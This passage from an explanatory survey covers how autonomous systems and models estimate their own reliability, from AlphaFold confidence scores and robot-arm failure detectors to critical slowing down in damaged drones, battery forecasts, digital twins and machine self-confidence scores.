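Four corners give eight coordinates, and the position and orientation of an aircraft have six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking. If the network's σ values are right, *T* exceeds a level *t* with probability exp(−*t*/2), so an alarm level of 9.2 would cause a false alarm on 1% of images. A *T* of 30 would occur by chance about once in three million images, so it almost certainly means something is wrong.

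In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position makes a runway of the known shape look like that. The researchers then added the same error to the predictions for all their test images, and the resulting values of *T* were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The check cannot detect errors that shift every corner in a way that exactly matches the view from a different position. The geometry then fits perfectly and *T* stays small, even though the aircraft is not where the system places it. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors at different corners become more correlated. The simulated fault was also large and well suited to the check, since it moved only one end of the runway. These tests don't show how often real faults look like that.

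### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, probably produces the most widely used error estimate. A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold predicts the position of each residue and gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT ("predicted local distance difference test").

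The actual test compares the predicted structure with the true one. For each residue, it measures what share of the distances to atoms within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of these four shares, so a residue with shares of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% scores 70. The true structures are available during training, so a small additional network can learn to predict this score from AlphaFold's internal description of the residue. For a new protein whose true structure is unknown, only the predicted score is available.

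Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) compared predicted and actual scores for 10,795 protein chains in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold*. The correlation was 0.76, and the line of best fit was very nearly one to one. Biologists can therefore use the predicted scores to judge which predictions to trust in general, though individual chains can still fall some way off the line. By convention, a predicted score above 90 indicates very high confidence and one below 50 very low confidence.

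AlphaFold's confidence score misleads people most often when they take it for something it does not measure. It rates only local structure. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold can predict the shape of each part correctly, and score highly on both, but place them wrongly relative to each other. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, estimates the error in their relative position. A low score does not always mean the prediction failed, because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape and a low score is a fair description of them.

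AlphaFold's predictions can also be wrong when its confidence scores are high. The protein 4E-BP2 is largely shapeless on its own and folds up when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold assigns high confidence to a folded shape resembling the bound form, probably because its training data contained that form. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with experimental data in *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses and Accelerate but Do Not Replace Experimental Structure Determination*. Many predictions matched the data remarkably closely, but even some very high-confidence ones had distorted shapes or misplaced parts.

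### Unfamiliar scenes

If a network can't be trusted far from its training data, a machine could simply measure how far away it is. This is novelty detection. The measurement usually takes place in the network's internal description of the scene, because raw pixels change a great deal for unimportant reasons. One method finds the distance to the most similar training examples. Another, random network distillation, uses a pair of networks. Network *g* has random parameters that never change. Network *f* learns to reproduce the outputs of *g*, but only on familiar observations *o*. The novelty score is the distance between their outputs:

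*s*(*o*) = ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖

For a familiar scene, *g* might output (0.2, 0.9) and *f* (0.3, 0.9), which are 0.1 apart. For a new scene, they might output (0.8, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.4), which are 1.0 apart, because *f* never learned to imitate *g* on scenes like it.

But an unfamiliar situation doesn't always lead to failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, on a simulated robot arm. They ran the arm 1,400 times in unfamiliar situations, changing such things as the lighting, the camera angle, the wording of the instruction or the layout of the objects. The arm succeeded in 751 of those runs, so an alarm that detected every change perfectly would have wrongly predicted failure more than half the time. The arm failed in 27.5% of runs with a new layout but in 77.5% of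 runs with a new camera angle.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tried to distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. Their system, FIPER, works with robots that learn from human demonstrations. It raises an alarm only if the scene has been unfamiliar for some time and the robot's choice of action is also uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, FIPER has the control software generate a batch of possible actions for the same scene.

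The variance of those actions is a poor measure here. Consider eight suggested sideways movements, four of −1 and four of +1. The robot may simply have two good ways around an object. Now consider two suggestions each at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, some of which lead straight into it. The variance is 1 in the first case and only 0.31 in the second, so variance gets the order wrong. FIPER uses entropy instead, which rises as suggestions scatter over more options:

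*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of suggestions in interval *i*. With four equal intervals between −1 and 1, the robot with two clear options has an entropy of 1 bit, and the one with scattered suggestions has 2 bits.

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. It needed no examples of failure, only 10 to 50 successful runs per task, which the researchers also used to set the alarm thresholds. It caught 91% of failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it left unflagged, was 78%, against 67% for novelty alone and 74% for entropy alone. Across tasks, balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, FIPER caught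 nearly every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

### Reading the activations of robot arms

FIPER infers failure from signals that seem likely to accompany it. If recorded failures are available, a detector can instead learn directly how a network's internal activity looks when it fails. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) does this for vision-language-action models. At each step, a small network takes the activations of the model's last layer, a long list of numbers computed just before the model produces a movement, and turns them into a failure score. The detector trains on whole runs marked only as successes or failures, and the main test is whether it works on tasks it has not seen.

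When the researchers plotted the activations, failing runs from different tasks tended to drift into the same region. In one run, the activations moved there after the arm dropped a pot. In some runs, the arm missed its grasp and went on to "place" an object it was not holding. So a model's activations can carry information about failure that its actions do not reflect.

The researchers compared several signals using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives averages for unseen tasks in simulation.

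| Signal | ROC-AUC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely part of the action | 62% |
| Variance among ten sampled actions | 71% |
| Distance from past successes compared with past failures | 74% |
| Small network trained on activations (*SAFE*) | 78% |

The first row covers only two of the four combinations of model and test, because the other models don't produce such probabilities. The model's plain confidence in its actions was a weak signal, and with one model it was barely better than chance. The team timed sampling on two models and found that drawing ten actions made them about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, while reading the activations took less than a millisecond.

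Some of the 78% may come from differences in run length, because the best version of the detector adds up its outputs over a run. Römer and colleagues found, with another method, that adding up scores catches failures largely because failed runs last longer. Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring detectors after 60 actions, when all 1,400 of their runs were still going. The same *SAFE* design reached 81%, so the activations do contain information about failure beyond run length. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the size and consistency of the movements and also reached 81%. VLA-Scope combines activations, movements and the type of unfamiliarity, and reached 85%.

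The alarms would be less reliable in use than these figures suggest. With a threshold of 0.5, VLA-Scope's score at the 60th action caught 71% of failures and wrongly flagged 13% of successes. But a robot that stops at the first alarm could stop before the 60th action, and each earlier check is another chance for a false alarm. When a run was flagged if its score crossed the threshold at any point up to the 60th action, the system caught 84% of failures but wrongly flagged 51% of successes.

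A detector trained on whole failed runs may learn to recognise the aftermath of a failure, such as a cup already on the floor, and so raise its alarm just after the failure instead of before it. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. They credited only alarms raised by the time the mistake became apparent. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%.

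| Test | *SAFE* (version with memory) | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 63% | 68% |
| Simulation, a new type of skill | 30% | 39% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 45% | 48% |
| Real robot, a new task | 25% | 26% |

Both detectors give useful warnings on familiar tasks, but neither does much better than chance on a new task with a real robot. The real-robot tests covered only eight tasks, so the exact figures could easily change, but the drop is large and also appears in simulation. A detector that learns from activations has the same problem it is supposed to solve, because a new task can be far from its training data too. Podolinsky and colleagues also set formal limits on both kinds of error, but these are guaranteed only for familiar tasks.

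### A drone that hesitates

Uncertainty can also show up in what a machine does. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in over 5,000 simulated flights with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone had a single forward-facing camera and had to fly between or around two box-shaped obstacles. In difficult spots, it often turned one way and then the other while its avoidance software kept changing the route. The researchers call this decision uncertainty. It could come from noise or from gaps in the software's abilities, and their method does not distinguish between the two.

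The researchers measured the drone's uncertainty from its heading alone, the direction in which the avoidance software told it to point. They cut the headings into overlapping five-second windows of 25 values and subtracted each window's average so that only the turning mattered. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on 17,191 windows of untroubled flight, so it rebuilds ordinary turning well but erratic turning badly. If the rebuilding error averaged over four consecutive windows exceeded 0.3, the system, Superialist, raised an alarm. Adding the drone's position made the results worse because the network then fitted the training flights too closely.

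Three of the researchers looked at plots of 731 other flights and labelled each as safe or unsafe, and as certain or uncertain. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within a metre of an obstacle, or within three metres on a path that looked risky. Superialist found 84% to 93% of the flights labelled uncertain, and 90% to 96% of its alarms were correct, but unsafe flights were harder to predict.

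| | More varied test flights | Flights from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 (13%) | 138 (25%) |
| Flights with an alarm | 30 | 162 |
| Share of alarms on unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
| Share of unsafe flights with an alarm | 52% | 87% |

In both sets, flights with an alarm were about three times as likely to be unsafe as the average flight, and about 10% of safe flights triggered an alarm. The share of correct alarms was much higher in the second set, partly because unsafe flights were about twice as common there. The same detector can therefore look good or mediocre depending on how dangerous the test flights are.

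Better detection of hesitation would not have helped much. If a detector had matched the human labels perfectly, 50% of the flights it flagged in the first set and 74% in the second would have been unsafe, because drones sometimes hesitate and then find a safe way through. It would have caught 64% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 89% in the second. In the rest (9 of 25 and 15 of 138), the labellers saw no significant hesitation. The drone chose a bad route and flew it smoothly, much as a classifier can be confident and wrong.

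On average, the first alarm came 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle in one set and 42 seconds before in the other, when the drone was still about 3.5 metres away. These lead times are long partly because of how the drone behaves when stuck. In one flight, it hovered and turned for about 200 seconds between the first alarm and the dangerous approach. An alarm therefore indicates that trouble is more likely at some point in the flight, but not when. This could still be useful to a pilot supervising several drones.

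The same people judged both safety and certainty from the same plots, which may have made the two look more closely related than they are. All the flights simulated the same mission, with stationary boxes and no wind. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding the drone's speed and signals from inside the avoidance software. Gusts could also produce erratic headings, and nobody has yet tested whether Superialist can distinguish the effects of wind from uncertainty about the route.

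## Detecting that a damaged drone is losing stability

A drone can crash on a clear route if its flight controller can no longer keep it steady. The controller runs a feedback loop that measures the drone's motion and adjusts the speed of each motor, often a thousand or more times a second. A chipped propeller produces less lift and shakes the drone, which disturbs the sensors. The controller then treats vibration as movement to correct, and its corrections can cause more vibration. Filters remove some of the vibration from the sensor readings, but they also delay the corrections, and a late correction can push the drone the wrong way.

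The damage is hard to notice because the controller compensates for it. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) flew a quadrotor with 10% of one propeller blade missing, and it followed almost the same path as an undamaged one. With 15% missing, it sometimes shot upwards out of control. The team, engineers from Delft and ecologists from Wageningen, looked for a warning sign that appears while the drone still seems to fly normally.

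### Slower recovery near instability

One sign that a damaged drone is losing stability comes from ecology. It is called *critical slowing down*, and it means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears instability. Hoefnagel (2026) explains in *Natural principle helps detect faults in drones and robots* that a healthy forest recovers quickly from a dry spell but takes longer and longer after repeated droughts. Eventually, a fairly minor extreme event can kill much of the forest.

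The simplest mathematical version has one equation:

x(*t* + 1) = *a* · x(*t*) + noise

Here *x* is the distance from balance, and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. After *n* steps the remaining share is *a*ⁿ, so a disturbance halves in ln 0.5 / ln *a* steps. If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance of *x* settles at the noise variance divided by 1 − *a*².

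| *a* | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

At *a* = 1 a disturbance never fades, and above 1 it grows. The noise is the same in every row, yet the fluctuations become larger and last longer as *a* rises. According to Clarke et al. (2026), the most common early warnings for tipping points in the climate are based on these two symptoms. Researchers measure how long fluctuations last using the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between each measurement and the next. In this equation it equals *a*, so anyone with a long enough recording of *x* can estimate *a* without knowing what produced the recording.

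A drone's tilt, rate of rotation, motor speeds and many other quantities affect one another. Engineers can break the drone's response to a small disturbance near a steady state into separate patterns, each of which changes over time as exp(λ*t*), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern fades if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative. The dominant eigenvalue belongs to the pattern that fades most slowly, and its real part approaches zero as the drone approaches instability. A pattern that fades without oscillating is multiplied by *a* = exp(λΔ*t*) between measurements taken Δ*t* apart, so *a* approaches 1 as λ approaches 0.

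When a drone oscillates, consecutive measurements fall on different parts of a wave. For a single 50-hertz oscillation measured 500 times a second, the lag-1 autocorrelation therefore approaches about 0.81 instead of 1 at the edge of instability. This makes a change from the drone's normal value more informative than the value itself.

Ecologists had mostly studied systems without an active controller, so it was not obvious that the same sign would appear in a drone. The team's preprint, *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025), includes a test on a simulated weight on a spring, with a slow motor to hold it in place. The weight would settle on its own, but the controller makes it unstable if the gain, which is how strongly the controller responds to an error, exceeds 4.59. With the constants in the preprint, a disturbance takes about 1.9 seconds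 to halve at a gain of 0.5 and about 8 seconds at a gain of 3. The researchers ran 100 simulations at each of four gains, and the autocorrelation rose with each increase in gain.

### From rotor speeds to a warning signal

For real drones, van Beers and colleagues measured the speeds of the four rotors. The controller acts on the drone only through the rotors, so if the interaction between controller and drone becomes unstable, the instability should appear in the rotor speeds. The circuits that drive the motors can already measure these speeds, so the drone needs no extra sensor.

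The researchers recorded each rotor's speed 1,000 times a second, filtered out frequencies above about 100 hertz and kept 500 measurements a second. They subtracted a moving average of three measurements (0.006 seconds) from each measurement to remove slow changes, such as a rotor speeding up for a turn, and leave only the small fluctuations. They then calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of these fluctuations over a sliding window of 300 measurements (0.6 seconds), which gave each rotor a continually updated value. A high value means that a rotor turning slightly faster than its recent average will probably still be doing so 0.002 seconds later.

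The team chose a window length that gave values around 0.5 for undamaged flights, which left room for the values to rise. The method applies signal processing to a closed feedback loop and uses no neural network or learned model of the drone.

### What the damaged flights showed

The main experiments used the DragonFly, an autonomous quadrotor weighing about half a kilogram. The researchers damaged one propeller at a time and had the drone hover, fly in circles or move between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They collected 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 without damage, 105 with 10% blade damage and 92 with 15%. At about 30% damage, the DragonFly consistently lost control. Its rotor speeds oscillated violently and it flew upwards, which engineers call a flyaway.

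None of the 247 flights ended in a crash. For some combinations of damage and manoeuvre, flyaways were so frequent that the team could not complete the planned five flights, and the analysis includes only completed flights. It therefore compares levels of damage among drones that stayed under control, and does not test whether the indicator can predict which flights will crash.

To compare the flights, van Beers and colleagues took each rotor's median autocorrelation over the whole flight. They calculated the probability that a median from a damaged flight was higher than one from an undamaged flight. This probability is the ROC-AUC used for robot arms in the previous section, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

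| Position of the damaged propeller | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Front | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Rear | 0.64 | 0.83 |

At 10% damage, the indicator is only slightly better than guessing, and for the front propellers the difference is not statistically significant. At 15%, it is clearly informative. Healthy flights have values around 0.5, and the typical rise is only about 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%. But healthy values vary so little that the middle half of them spans slightly less than the 0.027 rise.

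These probabilities compare single rotors, and three of the four rotors on every damaged drone had healthy propellers. Most of the rise came from the rotor with the damaged propeller. A warning that sensibly combined data from all four rotors could therefore do better than 0.76 for a whole flight.

The difference between front and rear was surprising because the drone looks symmetrical. The team thinks the rear rotors probably work harder because the battery sits towards the back. At 15%, damage on the left also raised the indicator somewhat more than damage on the right. The rear left motor ran 5°C warmer than the others, which suggests it had a fault. An engineer is unlikely to include a slightly faulty motor in a model of the drone, but its effect on stability still appears in the rotor speeds.

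A damaged propeller vibrates whether or not the drone is close to losing control, so some of the indicator's rise could come from the vibration itself. One way to check is to repeat the experiment with a controller that copes better with damage, as the researchers did with the HoverFly, a similar drone whose flight software relies less on the sensors that vibration disturbs. In 120 piloted hovering flights, the HoverFly could still hover with 55% blade damage. Its indicator also rose with damage, and the team reports that the values reflected its greater tolerance. This supports the idea that the indicator measures stability and not just damage. But the HoverFly was also much lighter and had different motors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software.

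### Wind, missing causes and unknown distances

Wind can be mistaken for moderate damage. The equation for *x* assumes that the noise at each step is independent of earlier noise, but a gust lasts for many steps and can make consecutive measurements more alike without any loss of stability. In the fan tests, van Beers and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the effects of 10% damage from those of wind. At 15% damage, the values were nearly the same with and without wind, because the damage had become the main influence on the controller.

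The indicator does not show how close a drone is to losing control. If the value rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the operator cannot calculate whether the drone could survive another 5% of damage or another 20%. The indicator also does not identify the cause. The researchers compare it to a sore ankle, which warns a person to be careful without revealing what is wrong.

This method also needs a reference value from a healthy drone. If a badly designed drone is already close to instability when new, its normal value will be measured in that state, and it may lose control before the value changes noticeably. The method also can't detect sudden failures in advance, such as a collision or a propeller breaking off, because recovery has no time to slow down first.

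### Calculated after the flights

Some press reports described a system that already kept drones flying. Electronics For You's *Nature-Inspired AI Helps Drones Predict Failures Before They Crash* reported that it had helped damaged drones adapt in real time and continue flying safely. The summary of Mehrotra's *A new technology teaching drones to feel pain* (2026) mentions real-time signals that "prevent drones from losing control".

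Van Beers and colleagues write that "we do not compute the indicators in real-time". They calculated the indicators from recordings after the experimental flights, and no controller received a warning. The HoverFly kept flying with severe damage only because of its ordinary flight software. Hoefnagel is closer to the paper in describing real-time adaptation as something the indicators make possible.

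The paper may have contributed to the confusion, since its closing discussion describes the feasibility of real-time monitoring as "demonstrated here". The calculation is simple enough to run during a flight, and the sliding window imitates live use. But a live system would also need an alarm threshold, and the 247 flights do not show how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

### Forecasting the moment of loss

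A follow-up from the same group, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), uses recordings of 91 actual losses of control on four drones. In 83 of them, the drone spun at up to 2,000 degrees a second, which set off growing oscillations until it tipped past 90 degrees. The other eight were flyaways.

An earlier Delft thesis, *Loss-of-Control Detection of a Quadrotor Using Critical Slowing Down Theory* (Chung, 2024), had combined critical slowing down with other signs, such as a delay in the motors' response. The new method uses autocorrelation alone. It first combines the four rotor speeds into three signals, for roll, pitch and yaw. For each signal it compares recent autocorrelations with two reference sets: values from healthy flights and values expected near loss of control. If *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the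 distances from the healthy and loss values, the similarity to loss is

*s* = *d*ₕ / (*d*ₕ + *d*ₗ)

With *m* for the median of the recent autocorrelations, the risk score is then

risk = *m**s* / (*m**s* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*))

Suppose healthy values lie near 0.5, loss values near 0.95 and recent values near 0.8. Then *d*ₕ is 0.3, *d*ₗ is 0.15 and *s* is 0.67, which gives a risk of 0.89. The method averages the scores for the three signals and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which was 0.88 for one of the drones. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, but the same measurements determine both *m* and *s*, so the result is better treated as a score than a calibrated probability.

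To estimate the time left before the drone loses control, the method runs the same detector over windows of different lengths, such as 300, 500 and 750 measurements. The researchers set the longest detector to raise its alarm at the moment control is lost. As the drone nears that moment, abnormal values fill the shortest window first, so its detector raises an alarm first. If the trend continues at the same rate, the 750-measurement detector should follow 450 measurements, or 0.9 seconds, later. If the 500-measurement detector responds sooner than expected, the trend is accelerating, and the method shortens its forecast.

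| Drone | How it lost control | Losses correctly detected | Normal flights without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | Fast spin | 48 of 49 | 5 of 6 |
| CineGo | Fast spin | 34 of 34 | 9 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | Flyaway, outdoors | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| DamselFly | Flyaway, indoors | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 |

In the one remaining DataCan75 flight, the alarm came before the dangerous spin had begun. The best of four types of neural network trained on the same drone's flights detected 43 of the 49 losses and raised six such premature alarms. The networks had to be trained on recordings of crashes. The new method worked almost as well on the CineGo when the researchers replaced its recorded loss values with an assumed range of 0.9 to 1.0, so a team could set it up without crashing a drone.

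The forecasts for the DataCan75 reached an average of about 0.44 seconds ahead. A pilot could do little in that time, but the drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second and could make about 1,760 adjustments.

False alarms are harder to judge, because the four drones made only 31 normal flights between them. Five of these, or about one in six, set off an alarm. The alarm on the SuperKnight5 may have been justified, since its rotor speeds were oscillating in a way that often led to a flyaway on that drone.

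The forecasts of when control would be lost did not transfer well to the flyaways. The average error was about 3.1 seconds on the SuperKnight5 and 0.7 seconds on the DamselFly, which is large given that the method's longest forecasts are about 0.9 seconds. Van Beers and colleagues describe applying the CineGo's detector to these drones "without any re-parameterization", but they used each drone's own healthy flights as the reference and changed two window lengths for the DamselFly. The method therefore needs some adjustment for each drone, although it doesn't need a model of the drone.

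### Comparison with model-based fault detection

The traditional way to detect a fault uses equations that describe how a healthy drone responds to its motors. A program predicts the drone's next movement from these equations and compares the prediction with the sensor readings. A growing gap suggests a fault. This method can reveal damage well because damage makes the equations wrong, but engineers then cannot rely on them to calculate whether the drone is still stable or which manoeuvres it can survive.

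The same weakness affects the safe flight envelope, the set of speeds, angles and rotation rates from which a drone can recover. Engineers usually calculate it in advance from a model. If a propeller then loses some thrust, the drone may be unable to recover from some states inside that envelope. When the Delft project began, its leader, Coen de Visser, told DroneXL (2020) that uncertainty in the models had limited the usefulness of comparable algorithms. Autocorrelation avoids this problem because it is calculated from the drone's current behaviour, which reflects even damage that nobody has modelled.

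An accurate model provides information that autocorrelation cannot. For the simulated weight on a spring, van Beers and colleagues also calculated two standard model-based measures. The disk margin measures how much extra delay or amplification the feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The backward reachable set contains every starting position and speed from which the weight can return to rest within a given time, here 12 seconds. As the gain rose, both measures shrank and the autocorrelation increased. All three changes indicated that the system was becoming less stable, but only the disk margin measured how close it was to instability.

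The two approaches can work together. Van Beers and colleagues suggest that a rise in autocorrelation could prompt engineers to fit a new model to the changed system and recalculate its margin. Doing this on a flying drone would require suitable measurements and enough time to identify the damage before the drone loses control.

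## Simulating the flight ahead

A program can use rotor speeds alone to predict a loss of control less than a second ahead. But whether a drone will get home depends on conditions minutes away, such as the wind on the return leg, so engineers simulate the rest of the flight. A program first estimates the drone's present state, including position, speed and remaining charge. It then runs a model of the drone forward many times, drawing random values for whatever is uncertain, and counts the runs that end in failure. Engineers call this a Monte Carlo forecast.

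Suppose a drone is 2,400 metres from home with 35% of its battery left. It flies at 12 metres per second through the air and uses 1% of its battery every 10 seconds. The headwind is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 metres per second.

| Headwind | Time to get home | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 240 s | 24% |
| 4 m/s | 300 s | 30% |
| 6 m/s | 400 s | 40% |

A calculation with the average wind predicts that the drone will land with 5% of its battery to spare, but when a simulation draws the wind at random, the drone fails in about a third of the runs.

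A realistic simulation varies many things at once. If 30 of 1,000 simulated flights end in failure, the estimated risk *p* is 3%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between sets of *n* runs, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percentage points. Most sets of 1,000 runs would therefore give an estimate between 2% and 4%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Very rare failures are a problem, because if the true risk is one in 10,000, a set of 1,000 runs will contain no failure at all about 90% of the time.

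The standard error measures only random sampling error and leaves out any mistake in the model. If the real headwind is 9 metres per second, the drone needs 80% of its charge to get home and is certain to fail. A simulation that never draws a wind above 6 metres per second will still put the risk at about a third, and a million runs will only make that wrong estimate more precise.

### Enough charge to land

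Many commercial drones compare their remaining charge with the charge needed to fly back, and warn the pilot or turn for home when the margin is small. In *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach describe a more detailed battery forecast that NASA tested on a one-third-scale electric aerobatic aeroplane.

A battery is harder to predict than a fuel tank. Its capacity shrinks with age, and its voltage falls as it discharges, so the motors have to draw more current for the same power. Supplying 400 watts takes 20 amperes at 20 volts, but 25 amperes at 16 volts. The remaining charge is also hard to measure in flight, because engineers can work it out accurately from the voltage only after the battery has rested.

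The NASA program uses an electrical model of the battery to predict the voltage for a given charge and current. It compares the prediction with the measured voltage and corrects its estimate of the charge. This produces a small set of weighted estimates. The program picks them by a fixed rule instead of at random, so it needs far fewer than a Monte Carlo forecast would. It then runs them forward through the known flight plan to predict how long the charge will last.

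The team counted a battery charge below 30% as a failure, because ground tests had shown that 30% leaves enough energy for at least two aborted landings. An alarm signals the pilot to prepare for landing when the aircraft is two minutes from that limit. The alarm has to come at least two minutes before the limit in at least 90% of trials, because a later one could make the landing unsafe. It also has to come no more than three minutes before the limit in at least 90% of trials, because an earlier one wastes flying time.

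Kulkarni and colleagues require at least 20 trials, which is few for a 90% standard. A system that met a deadline only 80% of the time would still pass, with 18 or more successes out of 20, about once in five attempts. Typical predictions of the remaining time were within 20% of the true value. The team tuned the program to err on the short side, and they accept forecasts up to 40% too short but none that are too long. With ten minutes left, any forecast from six to ten minutes is acceptable. They do not report how many flights met the requirements.

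The engineers also tested the forecast against a fault. In half of the flights in *Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System*, the pilot switched on a bank of resistors that drained extra power. The program received no signal that this had happened, but its model included a term for unexplained loads that it could estimate from measurements. The program could therefore account for the effect of a fault without modeling every possible cause.

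### A model of one particular wing

Damage can change which manoeuvres a drone can survive. A *digital twin* is a computer model of one particular object that engineers update with measurements from it. Karen Willcox and her co-workers developed one for the structure of a fixed-wing drone. Their paper *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) includes a case study called "Toward a Self-Aware UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle).

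The engineers built a library of models of the drone's structure in different states of damage and used them to calculate what the sensors would read in each state. They then trained decision trees, which are chains of simple tests, on these calculated readings to infer the probable damage from a sensor reading. In flight, the drone could then switch to the model that matched its current condition.

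*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (2020) adds probabilities to this process. Engineers first use experiments on an individual aircraft to adjust a standard model to fit that aircraft. During operation, sensor data update the estimate of the aircraft's structural health, and the updated model helps determine what to do next.

An example with invented numbers shows how an update can change a manoeuvre. Suppose the chance that a wing is damaged starts at 10%. A high strain reading occurs in 60% of turns with a damaged wing and 10% of turns with a healthy one. After one high reading, the chance of damage is

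(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

and after a second it is 80%. If a tight turn would break a damaged wing 5% of the time, the risk of that turn has risen from 0.5% to 4%. The planner might now choose a wider turn, which takes longer but puts less load on the wing. *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins* (2024) continues this work on planning under risk.

The "self-aware" drone's responses to wing damage in the case study were simulated. The drone can also recognize only the kinds of damage in its library. If the real damage is of a kind nobody modelled, the decision trees will still classify it as one of the library's states, and the drone will forecast its next turn using the wrong model of its wing.

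### Comparing a whole mission with a standard

Battery and wing forecasts each cover one cause of failure. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have developed a forecast, called machine self-confidence, that covers the whole mission. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides this forecast into five factors. The paper's running example is a self-driving truck that has to deliver doughnuts without being caught by a motorcycle gang.

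| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the person's wishes into the right task? | Unclear instructions from the supervisor |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? | A cruder model of how the truck and gang move |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | Too little computing time to compare routes |
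| Outcome assessment | Is the plan likely to meet the required standard? | An extra stop far from the destination |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks turn out? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

The researchers worked out detailed calculations for two of these, solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, they compare the simulated results of the machine's plan with those of a trusted planner. Outcome assessment compares the simulated results with a standard *z*\* that a person sets, such as a minimum number of points. If *p*(*z*) is the share of runs with result *z*, then

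*U* = Σ (*z* − *z*\*) *p*(*z*) over results above the standard

*L* = Σ (*z*\* − *z*) *p*(*z*) over results below it

outcome assessment = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. It is not a probability of success. In one of the researchers' examples, the standard is 0 and the result is equally likely to be 25 or −5. The machine therefore fails half the time, but *U* is 12.5 and *L* is 2.5, so the score is 0.67.

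Because the formula multiplies the size of each gain or loss by how often it occurs, a mission with rare but disastrous failures can get the same score as one with frequent but mild failures. For example, a mission that gains 2 points 99% of the time and loses 99 points 1% of the time scores 0.33, and so does one that gains 1 point two thirds of the time and loses 1 point otherwise. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For tasks that simply succeed or fail, they recommend ignoring the sizes and counting the runs on each side of the standard. If the chance of success is *q*, the score is then 2*q* − 1, so a 3% risk of failure gives 0.94.

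A machine can plan well and still get a low score. In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the truck followed the best possible plan for its model, but the gang still caught it slightly more often than it arrived, so the score was negative. On road networks with more escape routes, the same kind of planning scored much higher. A supervisor who sees only the score can't tell whether to improve the software or choose an easier delivery.

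The researchers turn the scores into words to make them easier to use. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each task and produced a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." How people respond to such sentences is separate from whether the sentences are accurate.

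### Twenty-five simulated missions

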